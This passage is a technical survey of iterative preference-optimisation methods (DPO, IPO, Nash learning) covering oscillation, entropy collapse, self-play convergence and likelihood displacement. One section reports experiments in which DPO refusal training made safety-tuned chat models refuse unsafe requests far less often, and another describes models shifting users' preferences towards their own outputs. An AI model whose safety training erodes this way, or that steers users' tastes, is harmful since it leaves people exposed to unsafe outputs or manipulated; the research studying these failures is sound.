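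However, no population of consistent people could produce an 80% cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes the classic case, in which a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but 67% of the group prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. Consistent annotators cannot produce a stronger cycle with equal majorities, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. Stronger cycles require judges who contradict themselves, for instance by using different criteria for different pairs. For a 67% cycle with a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, IPO begins to oscillate only when beta is below about 0.096.

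DPO becomes unstable more easily than IPO. Near an even split, it turns the same difference in win rates into a reward gap four times as large, so its limits on sλ are a quarter of IPO's. With beta at 0.1, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, a preference cycle in which each response beats the next just over 54% of the time is enough to make DPO oscillate. In real training, early stopping and low learning rates would weaken the oscillation.

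The convergence guarantee is much too conservative to guide training on text. In the worst case, the norm grows in proportion to the number of answers, so with 1,000 answers and fully on-policy data, the guarantee requires a beta above 250. Consistent preferences can also make the norm large, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how cyclic the preferences are. For three answers whose Bradley-Terry rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the norm is 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the 80% cycle.

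### Collapse when preferences are consistent

Without a cycle, the danger is that the policy becomes too concentrated. Chen and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences, where the answers have a single order and an answer's win rate never falls as its rival moves further down that order. All Bradley-Terry preferences qualify. The policy comes to rest when the update rule returns the policy it started from, which gives, for any two answers,

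$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{s}{1-\alpha}\,\big(p(A\succ\mu)-p(B\succ\mu)\big)$$

A tracking reference therefore multiplies the update strength by 1/(1−α). For the answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, with a uniform reference, a beta of 1 and data from a fixed uniform source, the best answer ends with a probability of 0.40 when α is 0, 0.47 when it is 0.5, 0.87 when it is 0.9, and more than 0.999999 when it is 0.99. When α is 1, the policy can settle only with all its probability on one answer. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, falls to zero. Chen and colleagues call this entropy collapse.

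A collapsed policy chooses the answer that wins most often, but in this example it never gives the second answer, which 27% of raters prefer to the first. It has also moved far beyond the RLHF optimum.

Limiting α or lowering s protects against collapse more reliably than using off-policy data. Chen and colleagues claim that sλ/(1−α) controls collapse, which would mean that off-policy data protect against it. But the λ does not follow from their update rule, where s multiplies the win rate against the whole mixture of on-policy and off-policy answers. In the example with α at 0.9, switching from entirely fixed data to entirely on-policy data raises the best answer's probability only from 0.87 to 0.89. If α is 1, the policy collapses even when none of the data are on-policy.

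They also ran the IPO rule on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a data set of model answers that people scored on several attributes. For each pair among four answers to a prompt, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 rounds, the average oscillation strength in the cyclic cases rose with both α and sλ, though it varied greatly between tables. In the transitive cases, raising either setting brought the average entropy close to zero.

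These simulations suggest that oscillation can also occur outside the symmetrical three-answer cycle. But the researchers did not train a language model, and the number of cyclic tables is weak evidence of how often human preferences form cycles. Scores on any one attribute always give a consistent order, and the cycles arise because the construction uses different attributes to compare different pairs.

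### Why a refreshed reference compounds the reward

In the Bradley-Terry case, the difference between a fixed and a refreshed reference is easy to calculate. With a fixed reference and unlimited labels, DPO reaches the same optimum whatever the sampling policy, as long as every answer has some chance of appearing. Another round therefore changes nothing. (Chen and colleagues prove that this independence from sampling holds only under the Bradley-Terry model.) If the developer makes each new policy the reference for the next round, however, every round applies the full reward again. After k rounds the policy is

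$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

which is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β/k. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, the reward gap is 1 and beta is 1. The better answer's probability rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two, 95% after three and 99.995% after ten, although raters prefer it 73% of the time throughout.

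Kim and colleagues raise this objection against REBEL, which fits the policy's log ratios to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as the reference. They extend the objection to on-policy DPO.

They offer two remedies. The simpler one is to keep the original reference, as their proof of fast convergence does. The other refreshes the reference but subtracts the implicit reward the policy has already acquired, so each round trains only on what is left. In the two-answer example, the policy has acquired a reward gap of 1 after the first round. This equals the true gap, so nothing is left to learn and the policy stays at 73%.

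In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) aim for the outcome that Kim and colleagues treat as a failure. Their target is the policy that always gives the highest-reward answer, with no permanent KL penalty. They treat iterative DPO as a proximal point method, which approaches a maximum in steps and penalises each step for its distance from the previous position. With unlimited data, the average reward after T rounds falls short of the maximum by at most order β/T, up to logarithmic factors.

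Because the rounds compound, the policy after T rounds is the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β/T. Its expected reward therefore falls short of the maximum by at most β/T times the logarithm of one over the best answer's reference probability. If that probability is one in a million and β is 0.1, the bound is 1.4 after one round and 0.14 after ten. When the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by a fixed gap, the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

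He and colleagues speed this up with momentum. After each round they push the policy further in the direction it has just moved, by a fraction m of the change in its log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \log \hat\pi_{t+1} + m\,\big(\log \hat\pi_{t+1} - \log \hat\pi_t\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here π̂ is the policy before the push, and the pushed policy serves as the next reference. With m = 0.5, three rounds accumulate 4.25 times the reward instead of 3 times, and over many rounds progress is about twice as fast. The optimisation error is multiplied by 1−m, which halves it at m = 0.5, but the bound on the error from limited data is multiplied by 1/(1−m), which doubles it.

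After three rounds with momentum, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 31.7% on a benchmark that adjusts for length, about 1.8 points higher than with ordinary iterative DPO. This small gain fits the theory, but a policy that is collapsing sooner could also have a higher win rate.

If a developer refreshes the reference between rounds, the number of rounds is effectively another setting for the KL penalty. Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.033. Stopping after a few rounds avoids collapse, but the policy may still move further from the original reference than the nominal beta suggests.

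### Nash learning: a target that tolerates cycles

In a preference cycle, every answer loses to some other. Nash learning from human feedback therefore sets a different target. Two policies play a game in which each answers the same prompt and a rater picks the winner. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Because both players have the same options, the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that answer. If preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium randomises. For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The equilibrium gives A with probability 0.33, B with 0.44 and C with 0.22, and each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against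 this mixture.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, it is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. In this example, a policy that always gives A loses to C 70% of the time, so its gap is 0.4.

Randomising is a drawback where users need consistent answers. Pásztor and colleagues instead propose a sequential game, in which a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer before trying to beat it. Without a KL penalty, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomises. In the example, the leader gives B, which loses to its strongest rival only 60% of the time. The follower then gives A. If the developer keeps running the follower on its own output, it gives C and then B again, so a user can see all three answers and choose among them.

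### Getting the last policy to settle

Self-play, the obvious way to look for a Nash equilibrium, trains the model against its own latest answers. If the reference is also the latest model, the update rule has α = λ = 1. In a symmetrical cycle, the deviation from equilibrium then grows by a factor of √(1 + a²s²/3) per round, which is above 1 for any positive s. A smaller update only makes the policy spiral outwards more slowly.

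The average policy over all rounds can still converge. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain this in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* using regret, which is how much more a player would have won in total with the best fixed choice in hindsight. For two players, the duality gap of their average policies equals their combined regret divided by the number of rounds, so the gap shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many simple algorithms meet this condition even though their policies in individual rounds cycle or behave chaotically.

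A developer could in principle release the average by storing every round's model and picking one at random for each prompt, but this is impractical with large networks. Averaging the weights takes fewer resources but does not generally average the models' output probabilities.

One way to get last-iterate convergence is to add a KL penalty towards a fixed reference. If updates are small, the penalty pulls the policy inwards enough to stop it from spiralling. The policy then settles at the equilibrium of the penalised game, which differs from the original game's equilibrium. This difference counts as an error unless the developer wanted the penalty for its own sake.

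Optimistic methods reach the original equilibrium by using a prediction of the opponent's next move. Optimistic multiplicative weights, the best-studied example, counts the most recent feedback twice and removes the extra copy in the next round. In the 80% cycle with an update strength of 1, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by 1.5% per round under plain self-play, reaching 4.4 times its original size after 100 rounds. Under the optimistic version, the deviation shrinks by 1.6% per round and is about a fifth of its original size after 100 rounds.

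Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the known guarantees for reaching a duality gap of δ in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Magnetic Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, needs on the order of 1/δ² updates, each of which requires solving an inner optimisation problem. The extragradient method EGPO needs on the order of 1/δ updates and has no inner problem to solve. For a gap of 0.01, 1/δ² is 10,000 and 1/δ is 100. Both guarantees apply to the last policy. Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure the feedback there, and use it to take the real step from the original position.

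For optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove linear last-iterate convergence after a burn-in period, so the number of further updates grows only with log(1/δ). Unlike an earlier proof, theirs does not require a unique equilibrium, but it does require one that gives every answer positive probability. This is a severe restriction for text, because every answer, even gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The theorem could apply to a short list of good answers that beat one another in a cycle, but it is unlikely to apply to everything a language model can write.

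The burn-in may also be long. The bound on it contains the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is a trillion when ε is 1%. The researchers believe the bound is loose. In their simulations with 10 answers, convergence was linear for every preference table. With a neural policy over 100 answers, the optimistic method outperformed the alternatives, while methods with a KL penalty levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty. The researchers did not have the resources to test the optimistic method on a language model.

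Cai and colleagues also recount the negative result that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to approach equilibrium, depending on the game. This is consistent with linear convergence because the linear rate depends on constants that can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their remedy converts an algorithm whose average converges into one that plays that average. The duality gap after T rounds is then of order log(d)/T, where d is the number of possible answers. Even for 10^470 answers, the logarithm is only about 1,080. But the proof assumes that players can store and average full probability tables, which a neural network could only approximate.

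### Answers that self-play never finds

Most of these results assume that the preference table is known, whereas a real learner sees only the comparisons it pays for. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that sampling from successive policies may never reveal the important ones. They study INPO, a standard iterative method for Nash learning with a KL penalty, and construct a case in which the duality gap stays above a constant through round T with probability at least 1−δ, provided that

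$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where n is the number of samples per round and δ is now a probability. The obstacle is poor coverage. The policy has a weakness that only certain answers would expose, and it almost never samples those answers. Drawing fresh data every round doesn't help, because each policy is as unlikely as the last to produce them.

The limit matters only when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1 the exponential is about 12, so the condition rules out almost nothing. At 0.01 it is 72 billion, and the method has at least a 50% chance of making no real progress after 9 billion samples. This is a worst case, and a reference policy that already produces the informative answers would avoid it.

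The proposed remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, trains an additional policy to look for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game and compares its answers with the learner's. A supervised term on the learner's own recent answers stabilizes the updates. Nan and colleagues prove that this removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they replaced the search with a practical approximation, which scored higher on benchmarks than the RLHF and Nash methods they tested. The scores support the approximation as a training method but don't show whether it finds the rare answers the theory is about.

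### When preferences change in response to the model

All the analyses so far take the raters' preferences as given. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. In each round, users choose among several outputs, favouring those whose features match their current preferences. The developer retrains the model on the chosen outputs, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

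This is supervised retraining on selected answers rather than DPO, but the two have similar updates. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round of retraining multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales. A DPO round with a refreshed reference has the same form, so the reward compounds over rounds in both cases. In the retraining case, the reward also changes in response to the model.

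Wei and colleagues prove that without outside data, the system has an equilibrium for every possible answer, in which the model gives only that answer and users' tastes match it exactly. The initial state determines which equilibrium the system reaches. If an answer's features differ from all the others' and it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and users' tastes, the system reaches that answer's equilibrium.

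A small initial advantage can be enough for one answer to take over. Suppose users initially value two answers with unrelated features equally, but the model gives the first 55% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(reward gap) and moves users' tastes a fifth of the way towards the model's output. The first answer's share reaches 78% after 10 rounds and 99.9% after 20. If the model had started at 45%, the second answer would have taken over in the same way.

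Adding a fixed set of reference data to every round can prevent this lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of such data, the system has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Their bounds are very conservative. When users choose as sharply as in the two-answer example, the bounds guarantee convergence only if reference data make up more than 99% of the mixture, but in that example a balanced reference set returns the system to an even split once it exceeds one third of the data.

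The drift rule is an assumption, although Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. If tastes move this way, the change cannot be detected from approval ratings, because in the example users' average reward rises from 0.5 towards 1, the highest possible value, whichever answer takes over.

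## Experiments on why preferred answers can become less likely

The theory of repeated rounds assumes that each round reaches its optimum. In practice, even a single round of DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers while the loss falls. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The loss can still fall because the margin between the preferred and rejected answers also grows when both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in some experiments it has gone to answers with the opposite meaning.

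### One prompt and one-word answers

Researchers had earlier attributed the fall in preferred answers' probability to limited model capacity, long answers or large numbers of training examples. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. After a short supervised stage, they trained three models with DPO and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

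| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
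| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

The notable gains went to variants of the same word that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so the fall in Llama's probability for the preferred answer from 0.99 to 0.03 would hardly matter to a reader. The harmful shifts occurred when the two answers were close in meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped the supervised stage.

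### Shared directions in the model's representation

A token's score depends on how well its row in the model's last layer matches the hidden embedding, the model's internal representation of the prompt. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's row and away from the rejected token's row. If the rows are similar, the two movements mostly cancel, leaving a shift in the direction in which the tokens differ. Other tokens may lie further along that direction than the preferred one.

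Suppose a model places answers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and training can only shift the hidden embedding along this scale. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the embedding towards agreement. A shift of one unit changes the three scores by 1, −1 and −2, so probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 for "Yes", "No" and "Never" become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but it also outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

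For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings at every position. Writing H_w for the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and H_l for the sum over the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability, or displacement. To test this, every pair in two public preference data sets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, was scored, and the same three models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. In every model, ranking the UltraFeedback subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the pairs with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn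 one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it as the cause.

The score also depends on length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a 10-token preferred answer and a 20-token rejected answer would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. Swapping the labels would give 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Real embeddings differ, but more than 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version of the score to select training data.

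### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same shift can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

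Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly favored one refusal over another, much as it had favored "No" over "Never". The models had generated the answer pairs themselves, so on-policy data alone do not prevent harmful displacement.

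Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more of the data was kept. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates more. The main comparison had no run on a random 5% of the pairs, so it does not show whether the benefit came from choosing good pairs, from training on far fewer, or both. The ranking still makes sense, because pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind of matching pair alone also lowered refusal rates.

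### Gradient entanglement

A more general account looks at the gradients directly. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. DPO moves the weights along g_w − g_l. As Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show, a small step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

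$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where C is positive. Each change depends on both gradients, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The preferred answer becomes less likely when the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². The CHES score has the same form, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

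Suppose g_w has length 2, g_l has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 4.8, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −0.8C and the rejected answer's by −4.2C. The margin grows even though both fall, because the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. If the cosine were 0.5, the preferred answer's log-probability would rise by C. If g_w were the longer gradient, both log-probabilities could rise, which is a problem when the aim is to stop the model from giving the rejected answer.

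The gradients align because paired answers share much of their text. Yuan and colleagues analyse two answers that differ in one word in the middle, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The words before the difference have identical contexts, so their updates cancel. The preferred token becomes more likely at the differing word. The shared words after it have slightly different contexts. Under the assumptions of the proof, lowering their probability in the rejected answer also lowers it in the preferred one, and the fall is larger when the shared ending is longer.

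Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were single words, less likely when the same word followed both answers, and less likely still when the shared ending was longer. But in the runs with shared endings, the preferred answers became less likely even though the measured gradients did not meet the formula's condition for this. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts when the effect will begin. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

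In summarisation experiments with Mistral 7B, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries rose and fell together under every method tested. With DPO, both tended to fall. Their average log-probabilities per token also fell with SimPO and IPO, so dividing by length does not prevent the decline.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trace part of the displacement to the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When a gradient descent step of size η lowers a token's log-probability, it subtracts η(1 − π) from that token's score and adds ηπ to the score of every other token, where π is the current probability of the token whose score is changing. The most likely of the other tokens therefore get the largest increases. The table shows one step with η = 1 on four tokens with independent scores.

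| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

D started with only 1% of the probability, but pushing it down raised A by 9 percentage points, most of which came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead spreads its probability over the others. This is one reason to prefer on-policy data, since a model's own rejected answers start out more likely than those from elsewhere.

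DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and if both pushes act on the same four scores, the squeezing cancels exactly. When B is preferred to D, B's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and B's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.48. Squeezing can therefore occur only when the two pushes act in different contexts, as they do once the answers have diverged. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in full answers.

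Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. In one set of runs, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Training was concentrating probability on the tokens the model already ranked highest, whether or not raters liked them. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

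The same softmax effect can also occur in methods with a reward model. *SPS* (2026) describes it in online reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of a badly scored but unlikely token also concentrates the policy on its top choice.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning, which makes them more likely before DPO begins. This made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO it beat a model trained with the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

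### The "3D" properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of decline in DPO training. The rejected answer's probability drops sharply, training deteriorates until it only suppresses rejected answers, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the data. All three stages occurred in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. Its preferred answers gained probability early but lost some of it later in the 500 training passes, while answers absent from the data became more likely.

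Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the observation. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the slope for the rejected answer is π_w/π_l times as steep as for the preferred one. With probabilities of 0.12 for the preferred answer and 0.01 for the rejected one, the ratio is 12, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But the same change in probability is a much larger relative change for the rarer answer. Per unit of log-probability, the two slopes are equal in size, as in DPO's gradient formula.

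This also undermines their argument that the gradients of reward models are balanced and that reward models therefore avoid the problem. They differentiate a reward model's loss with respect to the rewards, and differentiating DPO's loss with respect to its implicit rewards gives exactly the same balance. A more relevant difference is that a reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering one score doesn't force another up.

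Yan and colleagues also tested where the answers should come from, using mathematics problems and two Baichuan2 models. Off-policy preferred answers were the data set's solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Source of preferred and rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
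|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Preferred off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Preferred on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on fully on-policy pairs gave the best results at both model sizes and lowered the probability of rejected answers most slowly. The 13B results fit the squeezing account well, since both settings with off-policy rejected answers left the model worse than before. The 33B results fit it poorly, because fully off-policy training came second.

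### Remedies that rebalance the two updates

Most remedies strengthen the upward push on the preferred answer relative to the downward push on the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that many losses differ, at any one step, only in the weights they give these two pushes. From the entanglement formulas, the preferred answer does not fall and the rejected answer does not rise if

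$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{\text{weight on preferred}}{\text{weight on rejected}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

where ρ is the cosine between the gradients, assumed positive. They call this range the disentanglement band. For the gradients of length 2 and 3 with a cosine of 0.8, it runs from 1.2 to 1.9. DPO's ratio is always 1, so it falls outside.

DPO-Positive adds a likelihood term to DPO. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the term is a penalty of strength λ that applies only when the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference policy. In their formulation, the penalty raises the ratio from 1 to 1 + λ/β, so a λ of β/5 would be enough to stop the fall in the example. In their summarisation runs, DPO-Positive and three other methods with likelihood terms all made the preferred summaries more likely.

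DPO-Shift weakens the rejected side instead. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor f below 1, which makes the ratio 1/f. Applied to the same gradients, with the weight on the preferred answer held fixed, one step has these effects:

| f | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.8 | −4.2 | 3.4 |
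| 0.95 | −0.6 | −3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

A smaller f helps keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely but slows the growth of the margin, and at 0.5 the rejected answer starts to become more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that a small step has this trade-off when the inner product of the two gradients is positive but less than ‖g_l‖². In UltraFeedback's test pairs, the inner product was positive 71% of the time and below ‖g_l‖² 82% of the time. The team trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B and recommends values of f close to 1. With f set to 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

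On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks scored out of ten by GPT-4o, Llama scored 6.51 with DPO. With DPO-Shift, it scored 6.74 with f at 0.9, 6.44 at 0.95 and 6.12 at 0.5. The uneven pattern suggests that differences of 0.2 are partly noise. The clearest gain was in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On held-out preferred answers, perplexity was 4.5 for DPO-Shift with f at 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO. But perplexity reflects the probabilities that DPO-Shift is designed to protect, so this gain doesn't show that the model's own answers improved. A separate win-rate test favours DPO-Shift in a similar way, because the judge saw the data set's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it.

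Yan and colleagues tried a closely related fix, Flex-DPO, which uses separate betas for the preferred and rejected answers. On poem writing, with the preferred answer's beta at 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's beta below 0.08 did not consistently improve results further. They suggest that setting the rejected answer's beta too low makes preference training resemble supervised fine-tuning.

A constant factor does not account for how much gradients differ between pairs. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration adjusts the weights during training to bring the ratio into the band, without changing the loss. They report that it often kept preferred answers from becoming less likely across several objectives and model sizes, and often improved benchmark scores. But the band describes only the next small step, so a preferred answer can still lose probability early in training.

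Gradient gating reduces the downward push only on rejected answers that are already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's log ratio by

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. DPO therefore works almost normally until the rejected answer becomes unlikely, when further suppression would mainly cause squeezing. They tested four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters on two data sets. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic's data, log-probabilities changed as follows:

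| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after supervised training on both answers | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | 1.2 | −1.4 |

The margin here is the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities, not multiplied by beta. A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. Neither DPO-Shift nor Ren and Sutherland's remedy stopped preferred answers from becoming less likely, although the latter reduced the fall in unrelated answers. Gating prevented the fall in preferred answers, but so did Cal-DPO, an existing method that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and IPO nearly did. These methods also ended with smaller margins, but a smaller margin is not enough by itself,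 because Ren and Sutherland's remedy had one too. The table probably exaggerates the displacement in ordinary training, because all these runs made five or six passes over the data, while developers often make one.

Mouiche and Bahi treat the smaller fall in the probability of unrelated answers as a good sign, which is debatable because a good policy should give irrelevant answers very little probability. Their comparisons of generated text are better evidence, and favoured the gated versions across 32 combinations of judge, model, objective and gate.

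### Remedies that change the penalty or the optimiser

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived with other measures of distance from the reference policy. Each measure is defined by a function of the probability ratio. Earlier work required this function to be convex, but they prove that a weaker condition is enough to keep the problem tractable. A second condition is necessary to stop the probabilities of both answers from approaching zero. Their loss, SquaredPO, meets both conditions, and they report that it has stronger guarantees than DPO and performs competitively. Meeting the second condition does not guarantee success, however, because updates to shared weights could still make a preferred answer less likely during training.

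Another approach is to keep the loss and change the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. The paper's theory predicts that sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training technique that penalises such curvature, weakens squeezing.

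### When displacement is harmless

A preferred answer is known to be better only than the answer it was paired with. Suppose a model usually gives an answer with a reward of 2, and the data contain a comparison between two answers it rarely gives, a preferred one with a reward of 1 and a rejected one with a reward of 0. Let the reference probabilities be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and let beta be 1. The RLHF optimum gives the usual answer a probability of 0.97, the preferred answer 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.007. The preferred answer should therefore lose more than half its probability, and a remedy that kept it at 0.05 would make the policy worse.

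DPO cannot reliably find this optimum from such a pair because, as Pan and colleagues point out, its loss provides no signal to raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the comparisons. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that when both answers in the pairs became less likely, probability moved to answers outside the data. Whether this helps depends on what those answers are. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless for such tasks.

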